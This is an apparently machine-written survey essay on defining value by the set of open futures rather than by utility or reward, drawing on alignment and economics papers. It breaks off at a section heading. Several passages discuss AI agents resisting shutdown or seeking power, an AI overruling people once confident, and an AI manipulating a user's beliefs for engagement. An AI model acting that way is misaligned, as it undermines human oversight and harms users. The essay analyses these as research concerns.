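# Defining value by the structure of possible futures instead of by utility or reward

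## What it means to find value in possible futures

In some accounts of value, how good a situation is depends on what could still happen from it as well as on what does happen. Under these accounts, it is good for a person or a society to have many different futures available, to be able to reverse mistakes, and to have a say in which future comes about. Versions of this idea exist in welfare economics, information theory, the ethics of the long-term future, and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably act in line with human values. They differ from the more familiar approach, in which every outcome gets a score and the best action is the one with the highest expected score.

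### The branching diagram

Both approaches can start from the same model of the world. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, and an action is something an agent can do in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. If the states are drawn as points and the transitions as arrows, the diagram forks wherever different actions, or different chance outcomes of the same action, lead to different states.

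A possible future, or trajectory, is one complete route through that diagram from a given state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, write a trajectory as an endless sequence of alternating states and actions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, record only the states and stop after a fixed number of steps. Either convention works for a small example.

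Suppose a visitor stands at a gate where two paths begin. Path A takes longer but ends in a courtyard that opens onto a library, a garden and a workshop. Path B goes straight to the library, and the door locks behind anyone who enters.

```
gate ── path B (door locks) ──────> library

gate ── path A (delay) ──> courtyard ──> library
                                    ├──> garden
                                    └──> workshop
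```

A person's option set is the collection of outcomes they could bring about from where they are. A visitor at the gate has four possible futures. Path A leads to the courtyard, where the visitor's option set contains three places, and path B leads to the locked library, where it contains one.

### Scoring the outcomes

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. When an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

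A reward function works similarly but step by step, assigning a number to each pair of state and action. Developers train a learning agent to accumulate as much reward as possible. A trajectory's total reward, called its return, is R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Preference aggregation extends scoring to groups. It combines several people's preferences into one ranking or score, for example by adding their utilities.

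A utility account specifies value by scoring outcomes with one of these tools. Such accounts dominate work on AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls them "preferentist" and identifies four theses behind them: that a utility or reward function describes human behaviour reasonably well, that acting rationally means maximising expected utility, that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many should satisfy their aggregate preferences. The paper argues that most alignment methods assume at least two of the four. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, fits a reward function to people's choices between outputs and then trains the system to score well on it.

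If the library is worth 10 to the visitor, the garden 6 and the workshop 5, and the delay on path A subtracts 0.2, then path B scores 10 and path A scores 9.8. On path A the visitor still reaches the library, through the courtyard, but slightly later. The garden and the workshop add nothing to path A's score because the visitor won't use them.

A structural account defines a state's value by features of the whole set of futures open from it. The crudest version counts the possible outcomes, which gives path A a value of 3 and path B a value of 1. Researchers often take the base-2 logarithm of this count to express the value in bits, so path A is worth 1.58 bits and path B is worth 0. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reach the same figures from axioms about personal power. In their account, someone who can attain any one of k different goals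 for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so a person with only one attainable goal has none, however good that goal is.

### Facts about what could happen

Both paths can end with the visitor in the same chair reading the same book. Apart from the delay, the difference between them is a modal fact, meaning a fact about what could happen rather than what does. The visitor could have gone to the garden from the courtyard but not from path B.

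Skalse and Abate take the distinction between modal and categorical facts from analytic philosophy. The claim that nothing travels faster than light is categorical, while the claim that nothing can travel faster than light is modal, and stronger. Their example of a modal instruction is that a machine should always be able to return to its starting state. A machine can obey this without ever going back. The visitor who takes path B breaks the instruction as soon as they enter the library, even if they don't want to leave.

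An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state and action, whereas the truth of a modal fact depends on which transitions are possible elsewhere in the environment. Skalse and Abate therefore define a "modal reward" that takes the transition function as a third input, and they prove that no ordinary reward function can replace a genuinely modal one across all environments. In any one known environment, a designer can avoid the problem by working out in advance which states allow a return and penalizing the others.

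### When tastes may change

So far the utility account and the count disagree about the visitor, but they can agree if the visitor's tastes might change. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, before the visitor chooses a room, their tastes will change so that the garden is worth 10 and the library 4. Path B is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Path A is still worth 9.8, because the visitor can go to whichever room is then worth 10.

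| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility with settled tastes | 9.8 | 10 |
| Expected utility with a 20% chance of change | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Number of open outcomes | 3 | 1 |
| The same in bits | 1.58 | 0 |

The reversal in favour of path A requires only a probability above one in thirty that tastes will change, because path B loses 6 points if they change, while path A loses 0.2 points for certain.

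When the visitor learns about the change matters more than how uncertain they are about it. If they find out only after settling into a room, the courtyard doesn't help, because the best blind choice is still the library, which is worth 8.8 on average, while path A is worth 8.6 after the delay. Keeping an option open is a useful hedge only if the information arrives before the option closes. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), a survey of how economists measure the freedom that a set of options gives, makes the same point. The usual argument for flexibility fails unless a person's preferences become clear after they pick the set and before they pick from it.

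### Options as a means and options as ends

Under a utility account that allows for uncertainty, an agent will often keep its options open. It values them instrumentally, as a means to a good outcome. Valuing them intrinsically means considering them worth having even if they never improve the outcome.

In the lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen contrasted valuing choice as a means with valuing it for itself. In standard consumer theory, a shopper who loses every affordable bundle except the one they were going to buy is exactly as well off as before, which follows if choice is only a means. Sen thought it an open question whether economics had been right to discard the intrinsic value of freedom. He pointed out that even free-market economists differed on this. Milton Friedman defended economic freedom mainly for what it produces, while James Buchanan gave a defence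 that did not rest on its results.

The workshop shows how the two kinds of value can differ. It is worth 5 under the visitor's old tastes and, if nothing else changes, 5 under the new ones, so it is never the best room. Bricking it up leaves the expected utility of path A at 9.8 but lowers the count from 3 to 2 and the bits from 1.58 to 1. Someone who thinks the visitor has lost something either values the options for their own sake or suspects that the list of possible tastes was too short. These reasons are very different, but it can be hard for an observer to tell which one the person has.

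Foster's survey makes the overlap precise. It sorts methods of valuing an option set by how much the evaluator knows about the chooser's preferences. An evaluator who knows nothing about them can only count the options, a rule that the economists Pattanaik and Xu derived from axioms in 1990. One who knows the preferences exactly can judge the set by its best option alone. An evaluator between these extremes knows several preferences the chooser might turn out to have. Foster's own rule for that case ranks one set at least as high as another if, under each of those preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. Kenneth Arrow's rule assigns each preference a probability and takes the expected utility of the best option, the calculation that gave path A its 9.8.

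When the evaluator knows nothing about which options are better, Arrow's rule ranks sets by the number of options they contain. Suppose the scores 10, 6 and 5 are assigned to the three rooms at random, with every arrangement equally likely. A visitor with one open room gets 7 on average. With any two rooms open, the better one averages 8.67, and with all three open, the best is always 10. Expected utility therefore depends only on how many rooms are open. Foster notes this as a special case of Arrow's approach. A preference for more options is thus weak evidence that anyone values options intrinsically, since a pure utility maximiser who is ignorant enough will rank the sets in the same order.

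A good test therefore has to hold the best option fixed. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test. A person reveals that they value freedom intrinsically if they say that set A gives more freedom than set B, that the best option in B is at least as good as the best in A, and that A is still better overall. A visitor with settled tastes who takes path A passes this test, and they would need to value the extra options at only 0.13 points per bit to make up for the delay.

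Ferreira and colleagues put the question to 4,902 people in ten countries, who compared menus of hospitals open to two otherwise identical individuals. More than 80% passed the test at least once, but this was easy to do over 15 comparisons. A more informative result is that people attached intrinsic value to freedom in 48% of the cases where the test applied, with similar results across countries. Because respondents were judging on behalf of strangers, they might have valued options as a hedge against the strangers' unknown tastes, but the researchers checked for a preference for flexibility and report that it does not drive the result. People choosing for themselves may behave differently. In an earlier laboratory experiment by two members of the same team, participants valued a menu less than its best item alone, perhaps because they were afraid of choosing badly.

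The instrumental reading became prominent in AI safety as a worry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines an action as instrumentally valuable when it improves the expected outcome under whatever criterion the agent is using. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alex Turner proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal in this sense. Roughly, if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal under most reward functions at least as often as the second. An AI might therefore resist shutdown or gather resources without valuing power for its own sake.

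The options in that result belong to the AI. The forum essay *Optionality preservation* tries to apply the same logic for humanity's benefit. It recommends that any advanced agent that cannot predict what it will need preserve optionality, the extent to which many different futures remain accessible. The essay explicitly presents this as a claim about rational strategy, not morality. On its argument, humans would survive because they are a source of novelty. The essay acknowledges that this protection would weaken if people began closing off futures faster than they opened them. Being valued as a means usually carries this risk. Most structural accounts proposed as a goal for AI would instead have the AI protect people's options whether or not those people are useful to it.

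### Which features, and whose term

The proposals differ over which features of the set of futures matter. The simplest feature is number, where a state is better the more distinct futures it leaves open. In a world without chance, the measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note. Variety is how much the futures differ, so a second library with the same books would add little. Reversibility is the ability to return to an earlier state, which the lock on path B removes. Control is how far a person's own choices, rather than luck or someone else's decision, determine which future happens. Distribution concerns who holds the options, and Heitzig and Potham design their measure so that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the aggregate.

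Having several different possible futures does not guarantee control over which one happens. If a guard in the courtyard rolls a die and marches the visitor to one of the three rooms, three futures are still possible, and they are as different from one another as before, but the visitor has no control over which one happens. A measure that counts branches gives the same result with or without the guard.

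"Structural account" is a label of convenience for proposals from several fields that do not share a name and often do not cite each other. The adjective fits the aim stated in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which is to find a measure that an AI could compute "mostly" from its knowledge of states, actions and transition probabilities, without having to understand what things mean to people. The qualifier is fair because the AI also needs a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal, including social norms.

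This approach has no common name. *Optionality approach to ethics*, a short forum post, proposes maximising "meaningfully different" choices instead of happiness or utility, and asks whether such a view already has a name. One reader replied that deciding which choices are meaningful would probably require some notion of human preference.

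## The case for utility functions, and the objections to it

Much of the standing of utility accounts comes from a theorem. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. They derived the utility numbers from the preferences, without assuming that people carry numbers in their heads or that pleasure comes in units.

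### What the axioms establish

The theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its four conditions, or axioms, are these:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if a person ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
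- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third outcome does not change which of the two the person prefers.

Continuity makes it possible to measure value with gambles. The visitor at the gate valued the library at 10, the garden at 6 and the workshop at 5. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms, this means the visitor would find the garden exactly as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of the library and an 80% chance of the workshop, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. The numbers show only that the garden's value is a fifth of the way from the workshop's to the library's. Doubling them all, or adding 100 to each, wouldn't change any of the visitor's choices. So the visitor's 10 doesn't measure an amount of happiness, and it can't be used to compare their gain with somebody else's.

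Independence explains why the rule is to average. It lets a person replace any prize in a gamble with something they like equally well. Repeating this step reduces any complicated gamble to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst.

The axioms put no limit on what an outcome can be. "Reading in the library with the door unlocked" can be one, so some people suspect that a structural account is only a utility function in another form.

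### Money pumps

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that breaking them costs money. Suppose the visitor prefers the library to the garden, the garden to the workshop, and the workshop to the library, and holds a ticket for the workshop. They will pay ten cents to swap it for a garden ticket, ten more to swap that for a library ticket, and ten more to get the workshop ticket back. Each trade looked like an improvement to them, but they end up with the ticket they started with and thirty cents less. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

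The argument works well against cyclic preferences, but completeness is harder to defend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. They may find neither option better and still not be indifferent, which philosophers call a preferential gap. If they were indifferent, adding $100 to one option would settle the choice, but here it doesn't.

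A trader can exploit a gap in a careless person's preferences. The person starts with "stay, plus $100" and swaps it for "move", since neither seems better. They then swap "move" for plain "stay" for the same reason, and have lost $100. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a money pump like this to defend completeness, then relies on completeness in arguing for the other three axioms, so those arguments also depend on whether this money pump works.

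Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, replied that the person can refuse any offer that is worse than something they have already turned down. After giving up "stay, plus $100", they will not accept "stay". Petersen later turned this into a formal rule of choice and showed that an agent with gaps who follows it cannot be pumped in this way. The drawback is that the agent's choices now depend on its history. Gustafsson holds that rational choice depends only on what lies ahead, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule's success is a reason to give up that principle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, because the rule protects the agent from loss and makes it no worse off, so it is hard to call the rule irrational merely because it uses memory.

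Even if every money pump argument worked, together they would prove less than people in AI safety have often supposed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing at all also maximises some utility function, so we can't predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it satisfies the axioms. They also cite a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no tractable procedure produces choices that obey the axioms, so a real system would have to approximate. The axioms are also not the only possible foundation for decision theory. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran describes the view that preference comes first as orthodox, and develops a modular alternative without claiming to have refuted it.

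### From one person to a group

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi extended the argument to groups. He assumed that each person's preferences obey expected utility theory and that the group's preferences do too. He added the Pareto condition, under which the group prefers one option to another if some members do and no member prefers the reverse, and is indifferent if every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

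Under the Pareto condition, the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility, and also the group's. Only a linear function preserves these averages, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

This result rules out many rules that sound reasonable, such as judging a society by its worst-off member. Anyone who favours such a rule has to reject one of the assumptions. The best-known attempt came from the economist Peter Diamond, who argued in 1967 against assuming independence for group choices. Suppose two visitors to a library want the only free seat equally badly. If their utilities are added with equal weights, giving the seat to the first visitor is exactly as good as tossing a coin for it, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that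 fair treatment is part of the outcome and belongs in the visitors' utilities.

### Learning the utility function

Nobody can write down a person's utility function, let alone humanity's. Assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, start from that premise. A human and an AI act in the same world and share one payoff, the human's utility. The human knows roughly what their utility function is. The AI starts with a probability for each candidate function and revises these probabilities as it watches the human.

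To learn from behaviour, the AI needs a model of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β E[U(c)]). The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose β is 0.5, and the AI thinks it equally likely that the visitor values the library at 10 and the garden at 6, or the reverse. A library lover would then pick the library 88% of the time, and a garden lover would pick it 12% of the time. Seeing the visitor choose the library once raises the AI's probability that the visitor is a library lover from 50% to 88%.

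Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to accept correction. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the visitor and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average and dropping the plan is worth 0. Asking first is worth 6, provided the visitor vetoes the plan exactly when it is bad. If the visitor judges wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which still beats going ahead as long as e is below 40%.

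So an AI whose only goal is to maximise somebody's utility can still leave decisions to them, and this is probably the strongest version of a utility account of AI. But its reason to defer weakens as it becomes more confident. In this example, the AI should ask only while the visitor's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. Once it is 95% sure of the plan, it should overrule anybody who errs more than one time in twenty. Under a structural account that values people's control for its own sake, the AI's growing confidence would not remove that value.

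Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that the AI in an assistance game can be uncertain about which utility function the person has, but it must assume they have one. If they don't, the AI is estimating something that does not exist. How much this matters depends on how badly a utility function fits a person, which several of the objections below address.

### Utility without complete worlds

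The mildest objection comes from inside the expected-utility tradition. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against "reductive utility", the view that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that utility is a function from worlds to numbers, and that a computer could calculate this function to any desired precision.

One objection to utility functions concerns ontology, the list of things an agent takes to exist. People care about friends and beauty. A utility function defined over worlds made of quarks needs a detector that finds friends among the quarks, and the detector stops working when physicists replace quarks with something else in their theories.

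A preference can be easy to understand and still be uncomputable as a function of worlds. For example, an agent might get 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads a world's history day by day can output 10 when it finds the press. If the agent never presses the button, the program keeps searching forever and never outputs −10.

Demski's remedy comes from the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who attach utilities to events instead of worlds. An event can be as coarse as "it rains tomorrow", and no complete worlds need lie underneath. The main requirement is that the numbers average properly. For two events that exclude each other,

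U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The agent with the button no longer has to evaluate a whole history. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance to never pressing and spreads the other 90% over the coming days, with each day getting half the probability of the day before. Its expected utility starts at 8 and falls to 0.6 after three days without a press and to −5.6 after five. The agent can compute these values, and they give it every reason to press at once.

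A critical reviewer, posting beneath Demski's essay, accepts that ontology is a real problem but finds the remedy incomplete, because nobody has said what language the events are described in or how their utilities should change as the agent learns. The reviewer would keep the utility function and define it over people and other large-scale things from the start. The button example avoids the computability problem only if the probabilities are chosen conveniently. If a mechanism presses the button when a randomly chosen computer program halts, the chance that it is ever pressed is itself uncomputable. Demski also concedes that coherent expectations do not guarantee sensible behaviour. In more complicated cases, an agent can put off a task forever while always believing that it will soon do it.

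Utility functions and structural accounts both assign scores, and both need a list of states to do so. A structural account that counts possible futures has to count the states on its list, and the count changes whenever physics, or just a different choice of description, changes the list. The need for a list therefore doesn't rule out utility functions or favor a structural account over them.

### Values that do not share a scale

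Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferential gaps are a permanent feature of human values. A person may care about both liberty and security but have no rate at which to trade one for the other. If so, no single utility function represents that person's preferences.

Some evidence suggests that people do have such gaps in their preferences. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a short overview of the debate, reports two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as showing that incomplete preferences are real, but inconsistent choices could also come from confusion or boredom.

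A defender of utility can replace the single utility function with a set of them. The AI then ranks two options only when every function in the set agrees on which is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend tools of this kind, and they think rationality requires only that a person could rank the remaining pairs without contradiction. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, because the AI must still pick one option when it acts. It can do so only by applying an unstated weighting of the functions, by choosing arbitrarily, or by asking a human each time, which Spizzirri thinks does not scale.

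That last option deserves more credit, because people want an AI to ask them about major decisions such as whether to emigrate, even if they don't want it to ask about minor ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of an AI that nudges people into particular careers because its designers had it rank careers that the people themselves had not yet ranked. If there is no fact yet about which career is better for someone, no ranking by the AI can be correct, and the sensible course is to keep both careers available until the person decides. Incommensurability therefore gives a structural account some support, because it is a reason to care whether the choice remains with the person.

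Doubting that all values share a scale is less of a reason to replace utility with a numerical measure of possible futures. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power in bits ranks every pair of situations, just as a utility function does. Someone who doubts that liberty and security share a scale may well doubt that the freedom to emigrate and the freedom to change careers share one.

Gaps in the AI's own preferences could also be useful. If an assistant is rewarded for carrying out its current instruction and maximizes its total reward over time, it has an incentive to talk its user into giving easier instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on Thornley's work on shutdown, suggest giving the assistant complete preferences among histories with the same schedule of instructions and no preferences between histories with different schedules. It would then do each job well and have no reason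 to influence which job it gets. They say it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale.

### Preferences without reasons

Another objection is that a preference for A over B doesn't include the reason for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept, in contrast to thick ones such as honesty or health, which describe a thing as well as evaluate it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, note that a person who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. A system that learns only from choices would help the person in the same way in either case.

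The largest survey of this question suggests that alignment researchers seldom discuss it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used utility maximisation in some form.

The choice of sample nearly guarantees the last two figures. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, three about training AI on human feedback and one about a general assistant, and gathered papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. Training on human feedback relies on preferences and maximises a reward by design, and they themselves call the 87% unsurprising. The sample also leaves out the last two years of work. Agreement between annotators was uneven, too. Smart and colleagues put it at around 85% overall, but the fifteen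 rates they list average only 70%. Two annotators agreed about 84% of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation, 75% on whether it defined value, and barely half the time on whether it treated values as thin or thick, or as fixed or changing, so the survey's figures on those last two points are unreliable. The finding that most papers never define values is firmer and more damaging.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" as the alternative, which would represent a value together with its structure: what it is about, what justifies it and how it relates to other values. They reject both preferences and plain text as ways to represent values. The instruction "be helpful", for example, does not by itself determine whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts without giving answers.

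Their main example is moral graph elicitation, in which Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what a person would attend to in choosing a good response, such as whether it is kind or supportive, because asking for preferences would split people into two camps and asking for principles would produce slogans. The method counts something as a value only if the person uses it in choosing and it is more than a means to something else.

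Edelman and colleagues admit that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Another question is who decides what counts as a real value and what is only a craving or a slogan. They answer that attempts to correct preferences, for instance by discounting choices made under addiction, already depend on such judgements but hide them. That is a fair answer to a defender of preferences, though it does not make the judgements any easier.

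The complaint that preferences carry too little information about what people care about does not favour a structural account, because a count of open futures carries even less. The two approaches can still be compatible. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which Heitzig co-wrote, lists among its examples an account of AI assistance based on people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

### Means mistaken for ends

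A preference alone isn't enough to tell whether a person wants something for itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

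They then build a tiny world in which this confusion is disastrous.

```
common state (0) ──slow──> means (−1) ──> end (+M) ──> common state
                             │
                             └── or stay here
```

In the common state, each attempt the agent makes to move on succeeds with only a small probability ε. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step it spends in the means state. In the end state, it receives a large reward M and returns to the start.

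If M = 100 and ε = 1/100, one full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Staying at the means earns −1 per step, the worst result possible. But if a designer gives the means a reward of 5, because reaching it is a sign of progress, then by the designer's score going round earns 1.03 per step and staying at the means earns 5, so an agent that maximises this score will stay there forever.

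Marklund and colleagues define how much a reward function conflates the true reward of each state, r, with the long-run value of being there, V*. It conflates the two to degree β if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals (1 − β)r + βV*. In the example above, a β of about 2% is enough to trap the agent. Their first theorem is that, in this three-state world, any fixed degree of conflation leads to the worst result once M is large enough and ε small enough.

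Ordinary reward learning can conflate reward with value. People comparing two clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but a common learning method assumes they judge only the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that this method learns the optimal value function V* instead of the reward r if the clips are single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

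These are strong assumptions, and the disaster theorem covers only the one small world, so it shows how the failure works but not how often it happens. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unpleasant ones are easy to stay in, but they leave a general theorem to future work.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) offers the beginnings of a remedy. De Font-Reaulx argues that values look hopelessly complicated only because people list them without their connections. Most of what a person values is a means to something more basic, so an AI could infer one value from another. For example, someone who has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin can still be confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten health and almost everybody values health.

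The proposed formula makes the value of an outcome o equal to its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. If she assigns flu a value of −50 and no flu a value of 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, her expected value is −5 without it and −2 with it. Being vaccinated is therefore worth 3 to her, but only as a means of avoiding flu. An AI that has learned this will stop trying to vaccinate her if she turns out to be immune, while an AI that has learned only "Miriam likes being vaccinated" will keep trying.

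De Font-Reaulx therefore defends learning values but criticises plain utility functions, which record how much Miriam values the vaccine but not why. The proposal is a good answer to the claim that human values are too messy to learn, but it is a sketch without experiments. It also leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief, such as whether it should buy cigarettes for someone who smokes because they think it harmless.

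Marklund and colleagues' result is a bigger problem for structural accounts than their supporters might expect, because options are the classic example of a means. If every room off a courtyard locked behind a visitor who entered it, a machine that maximised the number of rooms open to the visitor would keep the visitor in the courtyard permanently, much as the agent above stays at the means. Those who value options for their own sake can deny that this confuses means with ends, but they still have to explain why the visitor should ever enter a room.

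### Small errors and strong optimisation

AI safety researchers have long worried that human value is fragile, so that an AI pursuing almost the right goal could produce a worthless world. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) turn this worry into theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, training guarantees that the agent's value function resembles the human one in some specified way. The agent then optimises the world with ever-increasing power. They call the agent's value function catastrophic if this optimisation always drives human value to its minimum.

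In the simplest case, there are finitely many states, the two functions take values between 0 and 1, and they are guaranteed to differ on at most a fraction β of the states. The example is a railway junction with two switches.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
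| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three states out of four, but it will still crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic function can pass the test whenever β permits even one error. Twenty switches have over a million settings, so ruling out a single error would require a tolerated error rate below one in a million. The limit is looser if humans regard many states as perfect, because the agent would have to be wrong about all of those too to cause a catastrophe.

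In a continuous world, some catastrophic function passes any test of this type, however small the permitted errors. The proof adds a very thin spike to the human value function at the worst point. Random testing hardly ever hits the spike, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser finds it.

Knowing everything that people care about does not remove the danger either. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but trades them off at a different rate. It may serve as many meals as possible to people who hate the food. In general, an agent with the wrong weights can settle on any outcome where one good cannot increase without another decreasing, and at worst it settles on the one its owners like least.

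The theorems show that bad value functions can pass the tests, but not that training would produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the function with the spike unnatural and saying they expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require assumptions about which functions training tends to produce, which they don't offer. The danger also depends on unlimited optimisation, so they favour limiting it. A quantilizer, for example, might pick at random from the best 10% of actions instead of taking the very best.

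That is a reason to optimise less strongly, whatever the target. A measure of people's power is also a stand-in for what they care about, so an AI that maximised it would face the same problem.

### Values that change

The account of utility so far has treated the person's values as fixed while the AI learns them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when those values change and the AI can influence how they change.

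In the paper's central example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. An AI that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each moment by his standards at the time, will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective.

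The natural response is to pick a better objective, and Carroll and colleagues tried eight.

| The AI maximises reward as judged by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Objections from earlier selves count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Early values lock in, and the later self may be miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping them grow beyond that |
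| The person at each moment, with no influence on their values allowed | Doing nothing is often the only permitted course |
| The person at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI cannot plan |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every possible version, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Doing nothing may again be all that is left |

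An AI that judges outcomes by what a person wants at the start gains nothing from pleasing a later self, but it can still serve that person badly. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An AI that follows this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him at it even after he comes to hate it.

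They conclude that there may be no definitive notion of the best action when values change. They are still hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without resolving this question.

This is the objection to utility accounts that most supports structural accounts. If no version of Bob has clear authority over the others, an AI could protect his ability to decide who he becomes, instead of choosing a version to satisfy. But the example shows that it matters a lot which structural feature the AI protects. In the model, Bob returns to his old self as soon as the AI stops, so the change is fully reversible. A rule that required only reversibility would allow it, even though Bob has no control over whether the AI stops.

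Carroll and colleagues also note that the same states, actions and numbers that describe an AI promoting conspiracy theories can describe influence that seems welcome. If the AI encouraged exercise instead, it might be a good coach. They infer that a situation's formal structure may sometimes not be enough to identify the right objective. This counts against structural accounts, because anyone who hopes to judge futures by structure alone has to explain how to distinguish the two cases.

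Spizzirri makes value change part of a broader argument against any fixed target. The argument is that facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, that values conflict without a common measure, and that a capable AI changes the world so much that the old concepts no longer fit. For instance, an assistant trained to get users' consent may gain so much trust that users agree to things they would otherwise refuse. Spizzirri claims that the known fixes undermine one another, because collecting more data about choices does not help if the choices express irresolvable conflicts, and balancing several objectives does not help if their meanings change.

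The obvious reply is to retrain the system regularly. Spizzirri agrees that this helps but thinks it only replaces an old snapshot of values with a newer one, and wants systems whose values keep developing through their dealings with people. The argument is weaker than its name suggests. Spizzirri grants that it does not rule out every fixed specification, and it relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure, which many philosophers dispute. People also learn each other's values from behaviour, and do so tolerably well despite the gap between "is" and "ought". Still, the objection to freezing a target is sound, and a structural account partly answers it. Its measure of power would be just as fixed as a reward function, but people would remain free to change what they use their power for.

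### Whose utility counts

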